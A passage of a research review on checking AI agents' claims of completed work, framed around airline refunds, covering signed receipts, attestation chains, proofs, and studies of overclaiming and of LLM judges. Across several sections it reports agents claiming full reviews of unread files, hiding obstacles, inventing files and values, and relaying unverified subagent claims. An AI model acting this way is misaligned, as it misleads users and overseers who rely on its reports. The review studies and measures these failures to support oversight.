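| Citing a tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| Reporting that nothing was found when there were results | 91.3% |
| Misreporting a fact, such as a price | 89.1% |
| Misreporting the number of results | 87.6% |
| Presenting an inference as a tool's output | 82.3% |
| Citing a web page the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

These figures don't quite match the headline result. The six kinds of error were equally common, so the average of their rates should match the overall rate, but it is about 87%. The system also missed some invented calls, which is odd because looking up a receipt that doesn't exist should always fail. Perhaps it couldn't always tell which statements in the reply were claims about a call.

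The false alarms would matter more in practice than in the test, where two-thirds of the replies contained an error. If only 5% of replies contained one, then out of 1,000 replies the system would catch about 45 of the 50 bad ones and wrongly flag 38 good ones, so nearly half of its flags would be false alarms. This is tolerable for refunds because a clerk can resolve a flag by checking the ledger.

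Basu's method also depends on the model following the labelling instructions. Claude did so about 92% of the time and open models about 85%, and the system treats unlabelled replies as having no evidence. If a model labelled its guesses as tool output, some would pass the check, although the system could still detect wrong numbers and invented calls. Claims marked "Fully Verified" were correct 98.7% of the time. Most of the exceptions came from tools that had returned wrong data, which receipts cannot reveal.

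### Claims that rest on many steps

A claim like "you have three emails" depends on one function call, but "the new feature works" may depend on dozens of file changes and tests, so no single receipt can prove it.

*Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) uses signed receipts to monitor an agent while it works. The operator first writes down the agent's goal, its limits and the actions it must not take. Small audit programs, some of them language models, read the receipts as they arrive and estimate whether the agent is keeping to that document. If the estimate falls too low, the system prompts the agent to justify its last step, and can cut off its tools or pause it. This can partly show whether the agent is doing what the principal wanted, as long as the operator wrote the document correctly.

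In the table of results, Gupta's program took an average of 11.9 seconds to detect a violation over 150 test runs, compared with 21.8 seconds for a simpler program that monitored logs. The false alarm rate was 9%, compared with 12% for the simpler program. The paper's text reports different numbers, including false alarms under 7% and a 12.4% improvement in detection time, where the table's figures work out to about 45%. Gupta reports no rate of missed violations, which is what an airline would most want to know. Detection in about 12 seconds is also too slow to stop a refund that goes through in one second.

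*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that helps a person review an agent's work afterwards. The system copies the record of the agent's session, groups the events into steps, and draws links between them. A link can show that a step used a file, produced a result, checked an earlier change or supported a claim. The reviewer starts from the agent's final claim and follows the links back to the original records.

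In one case study, an agent added a route-finding function to a software library and reported that its tests passed. The links showed that the first round of tests covered only ordinary routes. The agent later checked how the library handles missing points, patched the function and added a test for that case. The final report mentioned one passing run, but a reviewer using the links could see which test covered which behavior.

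A program copies the events, but a language model decides how to group and link them, and Kim and colleagues accept that it can get this wrong. They present two case studies but don't measure how many false claims reviewers catch. *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (Chen, Yu and Wang, 2026) measured a similar step, using 2,335 claims from public fact-checking collections. The agent correctly judged how the evidence bore on the claim 67.6% of the time. It flagged 1,270 of the 1,435 claims whose evidence was contradictory, missing or mixed, but also 295 of the 900 claims that the evidence supported. At those rates, if only 5% of claims had a problem, about seven in eight flags would be false alarms. A reviewer can use a model's links to decide where to look first, but an airline shouldn't close or reopen cases based on them.

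### When one delegate vouches for another

Suppose the airline (A) gives a cancellation to an outside orchestrator (B), which passes the refund to a payments agent (C). A cannot access C's records, so it has to rely on B's attestation that C did the work.

Tomašev and colleagues describe four ways to verify a result in such a chain:

- **Direct inspection.** B looks at the outcome itself, for example by reading the ledger. This works when B has the access and the skill to judge what it finds.
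- **A trusted third party.** B pays an auditor, a human expert or a panel to look.
- **A cryptographic proof.** C proves mathematically that it ran a given program correctly.
- **A consensus game.** Several agents judge the result independently, and those that agree with the majority share a reward.

The consensus game rewards agreement, so agents that share a misreading would all collect the reward. Agents built on the same language model may share misreadings in this way.

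Once B is satisfied, it signs a credential stating that C completed the task to a given specification on a given date. The credential becomes part of C's reputation, and payment follows. B then submits its own work to A along with the signed statements from further down the chain.

When A delegates to B and B delegates to C, A has to check both B's work and B's checking of C. The second check is the weak point. In the scheme Tomašev and colleagues describe, A confirms that B verified C by examining a signed attestation from C that B passes on. A valid signature shows who signed the text and that it hasn't changed since, but not that B checked C's work. If C's refund call failed and B approved it without looking, every signature that reaches A would still be valid, even though no refund was made. The problem gets worse in a longer chain, where each delegate may rely on the signature below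 it and nobody may check the ledger.

Suppose 10% of C's claims are false and a careful B would catch 90% of them. About 1% of the claims that B signs would then be false, compared with 10% if B signs everything. A can check whether B is careful by looking up a random sample of the refunds that B has attested. In a sample of 30, A would find three or more false claims about 59% of the time if B signs blindly, and less than 1% of the time if B is careful. A single false claim is weak evidence of blind signing, since a careful B could easily miss one. A has to choose the sample after B signs.

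A can also ask for evidence that B looked. B's check is a call to the payment system, so the system can issue a receipt for it. If B attaches that receipt and the ledger entry it retrieved, A can confirm that the entry matches the fingerprint in the receipt and compare the amount for itself, so it hardly needs B's opinion. When B can pass on evidence like this, it is better than a signed conclusion. No such evidence exists for a logo or a research summary, so the attestation is only as reliable as the signer's judgment.

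Tomašev and colleagues would also let A challenge a result after the fact. A task counts as successful unless A objects within a set period and posts a bond, in which case a panel settles the dispute. For refunds, the period would have to be longer than a payment takes to arrive, or it could close before the customer had reason to complain. They also worry that agents competing on price will skip verification, and want rules that make it compulsory for financial transactions and health data.

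### Proofs that a program ran correctly

A zero-knowledge proof, which hides private data such as a model's parameters, is the only record in the table that doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. Until recently, producing one for a language model took far too much computation to be practical. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters.

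The overhead of proofs has fallen quickly. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved that a 32-billion-parameter model had processed 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words). The proof took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor and cost about 6.4 cents. That is 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, whereas Arun and colleagues had put the overhead of general-purpose proofs at 10,000 times or more. Basu's objection that proofs take minutes per query is therefore partly out of date, though 92 seconds is still much longer than 12 milliseconds.

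Sable's low overhead comes with limits, the first being that its proofs aren't zero-knowledge, so they suit models whose parameters are already public. The proofs also cover a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, which the provider would have to serve to its customers. That version's preferred next token matches the ordinary version's in 86.3% of positions. Anthropic's FlashProve does hide the parameters. Solberg reports that it handles about 111 tokens per second on one processor, but that by default each proof checks only one token of the output.

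*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lets providers keep their usual software and proves only randomly chosen parts of the computation. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth would make each proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

These proofs may not establish what the airline wants to know. They can show that a vendor used the model it advertised and not a cheaper one, but Song explicitly excludes the truth of what outside tools return. A receipt from the payment processor is better evidence about the refund and takes almost no work to produce by comparison.

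Proofs are more promising for small programs. *VET Your Agent* (2025) recommends them for an agent's local tools, which could include one that calculates the refund from the fare and the cancellation date. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes a proof for every turn of a conversation, covering the agent's tool calls and the origin of replies from outside services. Such a proof could establish that the payment service really replied "accepted".

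A valid proof can still prove the wrong thing. *Natural-Language Zero-Knowledge Verification via Skeptical MCP Tools* (2026) describes language models that produce proofs about statistical analyses on request. A model that picks the wrong statistical test still produces a proof that passes verification.

### Who authorised what

Logs, receipts and proofs record what happened. To decide whether it should have happened, the airline also needs a record of what it permitted. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a record, extending the standards people use to sign in to one website with an account from another. It consists of three tokens. The first identifies the user and the second identifies the agent. The user signs the third, the delegation token, which refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and when the permission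 expires. A service that receives a request from the agent can check all three before acting.

Permissions can also pass from one agent to another. In one example, a project-management agent requests financial data from an accounting agent and describes in ordinary language what the user has allowed. The accounting agent replies with its precise reading of the permission, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset, and the user or the project-management agent approves it. The accounting agent can then return a receipt listing what it did and which data it used.

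Comparing authorisations with receipts reveals problems that neither shows alone. If the airline authorised one refund of $686 and the processor issued receipts for two, both receipts are genuine but the second refund was unauthorised. If an authorisation has no receipt, the refund probably never happened. Payment companies are already building on this idea. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a Google protocol in which the user signs a mandate tied to a specific transaction's contents and gets a receipt back. The paper's own design also issues a single-use credential, which would block the second refund before any money moved.

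South and colleagues did not test their design, and they acknowledge that a language model can make errors when translating a user's wishes into formal permissions. They propose that the user review the result, which again depends on people reading requests before approving them.

It also matters whose wishes the permission records. With the mother's ticket, the orchestrator's authorisation and the receipt would both show $686. If the customer had signed the permission herself, for one ticket at $343, comparing it with the receipt would have exposed the mistake.

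## Experiments on agents' completion claims

Logs and receipts let a delegator compare an agent's report with what the agent did. Researchers have made the same comparison in thousands of controlled runs to find out how often the two differ and what makes a false report more likely. Advani checked the final state of the system, but in several of these experiments researchers checked the agent's own record, which also works for tasks that change nothing, such as reading a set of files.

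### Reviews that skipped files

Suppose the airline asks an agent to read 240 complaints and list any that mention an injury. The agent reports that it read them all and found two. The airline has no ledger to check that report against.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested agents on five tasks of this kind, which they call OverclaimBench. They planted defects in the files for the agents to find:

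| Task | Files to review | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Audit the security of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
| Review the security of a company's cloud infrastructure | 100 | 1 |
| Decide whether payments software is ready for release | 221 | 4 |
| Decide whether a set of mathematical proofs is ready for sign-off | 240 | 3 |
| Plan a software team's next period of work from its backlog | 519 | 3 |

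The agents could have completed every task, because the tools worked and even the largest set of files filled only 76% of the smallest context window among the eight proprietary models. The prompts put no pressure on the agents and included a request to explain what their review had covered.

Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code. This left 1,140 runs. The proprietary models ran in their developers' coding programs, such as Claude Code and Codex, and the four open models ran in Claude Code.

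A program then searched each run's record of tool calls. It counted a file as read if the agent had seen at least one line that appeared in no other file. This rule is lenient, since an agent that searched the complaints for "injury" and saw one matching line would get credit for reading that whole complaint. For runs that still missed a file, a language model compared the agent's report with the list of missed files and decided whether the report disclosed that they had not been read.

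| Outcome | Runs | Share of all runs | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 366 | 32.1% | |
| Missed files and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Missed files and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% |
| Missed files and claimed a full review | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% |

Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent wrote a misleading report that either claimed full coverage or hid the gap. That rate ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

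Some of the false claims were extreme. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all in full. In another, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read all 221 files of the payments software, "not a sample", but it had not opened 46 of them, including the one that contained the only defect it missed. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it.

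Omissions can be harder to spot. GPT-5.6 Terra truthfully reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but compiling a file doesn't show the model its contents, and the agent had left 85 files unread. In 65.9% of its incomplete runs, Grok 4.6 didn't mention that its review was incomplete. It explicitly claimed a full review in another 9.8%, the lowest rate of any model, so counting only explicit falsehoods would make it look like the most honest model.

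The omissions are open to argument, because searching selectively can be a sensible way to review a large collection, and an agent that describes what it covered may neglect to list what it left out. The 52.8% that claimed a full review are therefore firmer evidence of misreporting than the 80.4% as a whole.

Smyth and colleagues checked the judge by having it classify each incomplete run eight times. It gave the same verdict all eight times for 91.1% of the runs, and most of the disagreements were over whether a report had claimed full coverage or only left out the gap. The judge is therefore consistent, but this test would not reveal an error that it makes every time.

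### What the unread files contained

Skipping files caused agents to miss defects. They reported 83.2% of planted defects when all the relevant lines had appeared in their tools' output, but 1.8% when any of those lines were missing. Runs that explicitly overclaimed missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for runs that read something from every file.

Runs that admitted a gap missed even more, at 76.8%, because agents admitted gaps unusually often in the proof review, where the defects were hard to find. The difference between 58.2% and 32.4% may also partly reflect which tasks the agents skimped on. Admitting a gap lets the user know what still needs checking. In one proof review, Claude Opus 5 named the 74 proofs it had read line by line and called 113 unread ones "the main gap in what I'm telling you". The user could then ask someone to read the 113, but would have had no reason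 to if the agent had claimed to have read everything.

An agent can also open a file without checking what it says. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file containing a faulty proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In some runs, the model approved the proof after restating the faulty step in its correct form, without mentioning the change. In those runs it also reported that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one without any. The model may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking what was written. A check that only counted the files opened in the log would pass, because the agent had opened the file.

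### Handing the reading to subagents

An orchestrator might do better because it can divide 240 files among several delegates. Smyth and colleagues tested this in a further 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models. They told the models to use subagents for substantial parts of the work in half the runs, and not to use any in the other half.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
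| Files read, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Lines read, on average | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Incomplete reviews with a misleading report | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Incomplete reviews that claimed to be complete | 60.5% | 50.3% |

Subagents clearly improved the reviews, and misleading reports fell from 276 to 183 out of 600 because fewer reviews were incomplete. But when a review with subagents did miss files, the report almost never mentioned it.

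The reviews that stayed incomplete differed between the two groups, so the rise from 80.7% to 93.8% does not prove that delegation makes agents less honest. The averages imply that an incomplete review missed about 23% of the files when the agent worked without subagents and about 8% when it used them, and an agent may be less likely to mention a small gap. The increase came from the Claude models, whose rate rose from about 65% to 88%. The GPT models' rate was above 90% with or without subagents.

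Alternatively, the main agent may not have known about the gap. Smyth and colleagues counted everything that the main agent and its subagents read between them. If a subagent skipped ten files and reported that it had finished, the main agent could repeat a false claim without inventing anything. In a passage that Smyth and colleagues quote from the system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on testing published with the model, Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

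This is the blind attestation problem inside a single product. The main agent can avoid it by checking what its subagents send back. In one run, Claude Fable 5 had six subagents read the payments software, then itself checked each serious finding against the source files. It reported all four defects.

### A test designed to be demanding

The 67.9% figure does not measure how often agents leave ordinary work unfinished. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to require thorough review, with large collections and defects whose evidence was spread across several files. They did so partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behavior. Five tasks are also a small sample of the work people give to agents.

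The researchers refined the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its developer. Agents might also behave better than usual when they recognise a test, so the true rates of misreporting could be higher. To keep the files out of future training data, only vetted researchers can get them, which makes the results harder to reproduce. The study still shows that capable agents can misreport a feasible task without any pressure to do so.

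### Tasks that could not be done

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models as agents on 200 tasks of five kinds, which they could not complete as asked. An honest agent would have reported the obstacle. GPT-5 judged all the replies, including its own.

| Obstacle | Average share of runs that concealed it | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file is broken | 62.5% | 62.5% |
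| The file lacks the information needed | 76.4% | 75.0% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | 53.6% | 42.5% |
| There is no tool for downloading the file | 72.1% | 72.5% |
| The file to download does not exist | 60.7% | 0.0% |

When the file was unreadable, agents that concealed the failure answered from the similar file without disclosing the switch. When the file to download did not exist, agents wrote a fake one and passed it off as real in 45% of runs on average. The records show that some agents had evidence that they had failed. One agent's code printed "Dose found: None", and the agent then gave the user a specific dose.

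Agents concealed obstacles more often when a task required an answer in a fixed format, such as a choice from a list. Many of the tasks had this requirement, which left no obvious place to report that a file would not open. In tests with three models, removing the requirement reduced concealment from 87.5–95% of runs to 47.5–72.5%. Telling the agents not to guess and to report problems also helped, but they still concealed the obstacle in 25–50% of runs.

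Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, propose the less sinister explanation that agents often get no clear signal that a tool has failed. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values such as an account balance, required it to call a tool, and made the tool return nothing usable. The main analysis covered 688 questions. They counted a reply as dishonest if it invented a value, passed on a meaningless one without a warning, or gave a false excuse for not answering.

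Overall, 14.1% of replies were dishonest. None were dishonest when the tool returned an error status, but 45.3% were when it returned "ok" with the value blacked out. For the airline, a refund tool that returns "ok" with an unreadable confirmation number may therefore be more dangerous than one that returns an error.

Sethi and colleagues then added an instruction to begin each reply with a line stating whether the retrieval had worked or failed. Dishonest replies fell to 0.87%. Instructions to verify the tool's output helped less. According to the researchers, the status line worked better because it gave the model an acceptable alternative to answering. They also examined the prompts of nine agent frameworks and found that none included instructions for what to do when a tool fails.

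Adding the line takes little effort, and the airline's software could read it automatically. But every tool in this experiment failed, so it couldn't measure how often the instruction would lead a model to declare failure after a success. If a model falsely declared that a refund had failed, that could trigger a second payment.

Clear error messages do not always stop an agent from concealing a failure. Guo and colleagues' broken tools returned errors, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still concealed the failure in half of the tasks with a broken file reader. The kind of request may explain the difference, since it is easier to guess the answer to a question with four listed options than to guess a private account balance. If so, error messages work best when nothing else in the request pushes the agent to answer.

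### Calls that never ran

Sometimes the software around a model turns a guess into a false report. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested 13 mostly older models with simulated calendars, weather services, medical records and shops, and counted how often an agent reported a tool's result when no tool had run. The rate ranged from zero for GPT-4o to 42.5% for Hermes-3, a small open model.

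Most of these cases occurred because the software allowed a model to write a tool call and a final answer in the same message. The software then accepted the answer and ended the run without making the call, so the user received the result the model had expected. This happened in 462 of the 469 proprietary-model runs in which no tool call was executed. One open model, Qwen2.5-14B, made calls in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% when it used its built-in format for tool calls. A developer could prevent many of these false reports by rejecting any final answer that follows a call the software hasn't run.

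Gurram also changed one detail of an agent's first call before the tool received it, for example by replacing London with Manchester. When the altered call went through without an error, 71.0% of tasks failed, compared with 26.3% for the same tasks without the change. It was rare for an agent to notice the change and repeat the call correctly. A receipt would confirm that such a call had happened even though a detail was wrong, so the delegator also has to compare the call's details with the request.

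### Reports made before the task is finished

To decide what to do next, an orchestrator often needs to know how far a delegate has got. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, studied agents' interim reports using τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. They told agents to end each message to the customer with a label showing whether they were gathering information, ready to act, partway through, or finished. A program worked out the correct label from the state of the simulated system.

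Four of the eleven models that attempted the full set of telecom tasks usually left the label out. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 gave the right label at least 87% of the time before acting and after finishing, but at most 11.5% of the time when they were partway through. Their wrong labels mostly named an earlier stage. An orchestrator that relied on such a label might repeat a step, which would be harmful if the step was a refund.

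Some newer models had the opposite weakness. GPT-6 Astra was right at every checkpoint partway through a task but at only 48.1% of checkpoints after the task was finished, where all its errors described finished work as unfinished. (The program could not read any of its labels until the extra formatting around them was removed.) Claude Opus 5 followed a similar pattern. Part of the difference may come from how models interpreted the label. For example, an agent that passes a customer to a human colleague has finished its own task, but the customer's problem is still unsolved.

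This caution depends on the situation. In a separate set of scripted tasks, Wang and colleagues removed a tool the agent needed and assigned the remaining step to another system. The task was no closer to completion, but false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models. The models may have taken "finished" to mean their own part was done. An airline that splits a cancellation between a booking agent and a payments agent creates the same ambiguity. It should ask each agent about a specific result, such as whether the money has been sent.

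Wang and colleagues also compared two rules for ending a run. Agents completed 13 percentage points fewer tasks when the software used their labels to decide when to stop than when it stopped once they made no more tool calls. Of the runs that relied on labels, 22.7% ended because a label was missing and 1.6% because the agent claimed completion too early. Agents received different instructions under each rule, so the stopping rule alone may not explain the gap.

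### Why the rates cannot be compared

These studies don't measure the same thing:

| Study | Situation | What counted as a false report | Share of what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Long but feasible reviews | Claiming full coverage or hiding a gap | Incomplete runs | 80.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | Tasks with an obstacle that prevents completion | Concealing the obstacle | All runs | 53.6% to 76.4%, by obstacle |
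| Sethi and colleagues | A tool that returns nothing usable | Passing off a bad value or giving a false excuse | All runs | 14.1% |
| Gurram | Short tasks with simulated tools | Reporting a result when no tool ran | All runs | 0% to 42.5%, by model |
| Wang and colleagues | Scripted, unfinished tasks | Reporting completion | Checkpoints | 6.2% or 64.4%, by situation |

The choice of denominator alone can change the rate substantially. Misleading reports made up 80.4% of the incomplete runs in OverclaimBench but 54.6% of all its runs. In an experiment where every task is impossible, there are no successful runs to lower the rate. The models also differ in age and ability, and they ran in different software. The software alone accounted for most of the invented tool use that Gurram found.

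The airline can't use any of these rates as q, the chance that a particular refund claim is false, and has to estimate q from its own cases. Changes in the rate within a single experiment are more useful, because the researchers kept most other things the same. These changes suggest, for instance, that the airline should make its tools return explicit errors and give agents a set way to report failure.

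### What developers measure

Developers also test for false completion claims. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic scores them in its system cards for the Claude 5 models, and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors in its coding traffic.

Some of the reported improvements are large. Digital Applied (2026) cites a test from Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 in which models summarize a coding session with failing tests and missing features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that the newer Claude Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to falsely claim that it completed a task, although its overall behavior was slightly worse than Opus 5's.

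In OverclaimBench, however, Fable 5 gave a misleading report in 40 of its 53 incomplete reviews, or 75%. The two results are compatible because the tests involve different kinds of failure. In Anthropic's test, the session contains failing tests for the model to report. In a file review, no error message appears when an agent skips a file, so the agent has to compare what it read with what it was asked to read. Sethi and colleagues found a similar contrast between failures that came with an error status and those that did not. A low score on the summary test therefore suggests that a model reports visible failures, but it is weak evidence that the model will disclose work it skipped.

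### Why agents overclaim

Smyth and colleagues discuss two explanations, both about training. One is specification gaming, where a model learns to satisfy the measure of success without doing what the measure was meant to capture. If graders see only the final report, a report that admits to 113 unread proofs may score lower than one that claims to cover everything. By the audit rule, training would then favour the false claim. OpenAI has given a similar explanation for its o3 model's false claims about its own actions, attributing them to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

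The other explanation is goal misgeneralisation, where a model learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere. Suppose the training tasks were so easy that the model always did the work it reported. The goal of finishing the work and the goal of reporting it as finished would then have earned the same reward. Even a perfect grader would have had no false reports to penalise, and the two goals would lead to different behaviour only when the model faced a long, tedious task.

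The remedy for specification gaming is to use graders that examine the full record of the work, while the remedy for goal misgeneralisation is to include training tasks on which the model is likely to cut corners. Neither explanation rules out the more immediate causes that Guo and colleagues and Sethi and colleagues identified, such as weak error signals and rigid answer formats. Training may create a tendency that appears more or less often depending on the request.

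OpenAI has tried to remedy this by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure, according to Smyth and colleagues. GPT-5, which had this training, never concealed that a file it was supposed to download did not exist, while the earlier GPT-4.1 concealed this in 42.5% of runs. But GPT-5 concealed each of the other four obstacles more often than GPT-4.1 did, in 42.5% to 75% of runs. The later GPT-5.6 models claimed a full review in 48.4% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs and gave a misleading report in 93.6%.

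This pattern suggests that the training taught the models to admit certain kinds of failure but not to report their work accurately in general. The training may still have helped, but nobody has tested a version of GPT-5.6 without it to find out. OverclaimBench is also a different kind of test because its tasks were feasible, so an honest report would have admitted that the agent stopped early, not that the task was impossible.

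The result also doesn't settle which explanation is right. Specification gaming would predict continued overclaiming if graders still could not detect unread files, and goal misgeneralisation would predict it if the new training included impossible tasks but few long and tedious ones. A developer could distinguish the two by training a model only on tasks that it reliably completes, with graders that read the full record. If that model still overclaimed on long reviews, poor grading could not be the whole cause.

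## Experiments on the checkers

An airline that can't rely on its agent's reports has to check them. It could query its own records, ask a second language model whether the agent succeeded, train a cheaper program to spot suspicious cases, or have a clerk read the reports. These checkers make mistakes too. Whether a checker is worth its cost depends on d, the share of false claims it catches. Several experiments have measured something close to d.

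### Failures that looked like successes

Advani collected 9,876 public records of agents serving simulated airline, retail and telecom customers in τ²-bench. The benchmark compares the final database with the correct one, and by that test 8,146 runs succeeded and 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message. Phrases such as "has been processed" counted as a claim of success, while "I cannot" or a transfer to a human counted as an honest failure. By this rule, 36% of the failures were false successes, 44% were honest and the rest were ambiguous. A person who read 200 of these cases agreed with the rule on 91.5% of them.

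The rate depended heavily on the model. False success made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 but 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which reasons in writing before it replies. In its reasoning, it tended to infer that the requested action must have worked, without checking.

False successes also varied by setting, making up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer had its own tools and could also check the state of the system. Advani suggests that a second party who can check the system may suppress false claims. But telecom was the only domain of this kind, it had just 15 false successes, and its troubleshooting tasks differ from handling refunds in many other ways. The study can't separate the effect of the customer's checking from those differences.

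### Five judges and a word counter

Advani then used five models as judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The main comparison used about 95 false successes and 105 real ones. Each judge decided whether the agent had completed the task and rated its confidence in that verdict, which gave every run a suspicion score.

The study measures performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Suppose someone picks one false success and one real success at random. The AUROC is the chance that the judge gives the false one the higher suspicion score. Guessing earns 0.5 and a perfect judge earns 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score under every condition:

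| What the judge received | Best AUROC |
|---|---|
| The full record | 0.576 |
| The record without the agent's last message | 0.640 |
| The record and a checklist of five criteria | 0.576 |
| Only the customer's requests and the tools' output | 0.605 |
| The record, with instructions to go through it turn by turn | 0.590 |
| The record and the benchmark's own specification of the task | 0.632 |

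The last row is the most surprising. The judge put more than a third of such pairs in the wrong order, even though that specification lists the actions the agent should have taken and the judge could have compared them with the calls in the record.

A much simpler program did better. It counts words and pairs of words in the record and learns from labelled examples which ones go with false success. On tasks that were not in its training data, its AUROC was 0.83. It takes about a millisecond per run, while a judge takes about four seconds.

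### Why the judges believed the agents

Advani's explanation is that judges treat a confident closing message as evidence that the work was done. Among failed runs, three of the judges rated those that claimed success at the end as more complete than those that admitted failure, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Trusting such language usually works, because real successes far outnumber false ones. But it fails on false successes, which the judge is there to catch, because they can end in the same words as real ones.

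This can't be the whole explanation. Any reader would rate an agent that admits failure as less successful, so the gap between the two groups doesn't show how judges confuse false successes with real ones. Removing the closing message helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 only a little and made DeepSeek-R1 slightly worse. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested the idea more directly by randomly varying whether judges of programming work saw the agent's final message. Seeing it did not make them accept more failed work. Li's judges were newer and could read the code, so they may have needed the agent's account less. But even in Advani's study, the larger problem may be that judges don't work out the database's final state from the record.

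The AppWorld runs support this reading, since agents there only enter a status and write no confident prose that could mislead a judge. The best judge still scored 0.54. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 0.37 to 0.27 when Advani gave it the task and a reminder that calls which only read data can't change anything. Both scores are below 0.5, which means it tended to rank the runs in the wrong order.

The word counter scored 0.95 on AppWorld, but this is weaker evidence than it appears. All those runs had failed, and the word counter was separating agents that entered "success" from agents that entered "fail", which a delegator could do by reading the status.

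### A comparison that needs correcting

Advani also compares the two methods as filters for human review, with each flagging the most suspicious 10% of cases. The word counter caught 72% of false successes and the best judge caught 13%. These two numbers come from collections with very different shares of false successes. The share follows from the other published figures:

share of false successes = flag rate × precision / recall,

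where precision is the proportion of flags that are correct and recall is the proportion of false successes caught. For the word counter this gives 0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72, or about 7%. For the judge it gives 0.10 × 0.58 / 0.13, or about 45%. When nearly half the cases are false successes, a checker that may flag only a tenth of them can't catch many. In the judge's set of about 200 runs, a perfect judge would have used its 20 flags on 20 of the 95 false successes, a recall of 21%.

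The judge's flag rates give an estimate of how it would have done on the other collection. It flagged 13% of the false successes and about 8% of the real ones. Out of 1,000 cases with 70 false successes, it would flag roughly 9 false successes and 71 real ones. If it could flag 100 cases, it would catch perhaps 11 of the false successes, or 15%, while the word counter catches 50. The word counter's lead is therefore real, although the published figures weren't a fair way to show it. The correction matters more for precision, where the judge would fall from 58%, which is above the word counter's 50%, to about 11% on the same cases. These estimates are rough because they rest on some 20 flagged runs. The gap in AUROC needs no correction, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common false successes are.

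### What the word counter learned

The most useful phrases for identifying false successes included "has been" and "successfully", which also appear in the rule Advani used to label them. Some of the program's performance might therefore come from learning that rule. But a version Advani trained without the closing message had an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.93 for one that read only the closing message, so most of the signal lies outside that message. Both figures appear to come from an easier test in which training and test runs could share tasks.

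The program learns the vocabulary of one business. When it was trained on retail cases and tested on airline cases, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to 0.69 or less. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised one version's AUROC to between 0.79 and 0.83. The airline would have to get those labels by looking up what really happened, so a classifier is more useful where checking a case takes a person an hour than where it takes one query.

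A classifier that reads text can also be misled for reasons unrelated to the agent. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) scored runs by how much their text differed from the text of successful runs. When they changed the model that played the customer, this method's AUROC dropped from 0.81 to 0.55. Their preferred method compares activations, the numbers inside the agent's model just before it acts, with those from successful runs. It scored 0.79, but only 0.62 on failures in which no tool had returned an error. Simply counting steps scored 0.72. An airline that rents its model from a developer usually can't see activations.

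### Newer judges

Advani's judges were already old in 2026. Li tested newer judges on programming work by 35 agents. The judges read a description of a software fault and the agent's patch (a proposed change to the code), but could not run the patch. The project's own tests determined which patches worked.

| Judge | Failed patches accepted (median across agents) | Working patches rejected (median) |
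|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 22.2% |

GPT-6 Sol was clearly better at rejecting bad work, partly because it rejected more work overall. If 70 of an agent's 100 patches work, then at these median rates GPT-6 Sol would accept about 54 of the working patches and 12 of the 30 failed ones. Failures would make up 18% of the patches it accepted, compared with 30% of all patches, so its approval helps but is far from proof that a patch works. The generic judge in the tests of planner-written checks had the same weakness to a greater degree.

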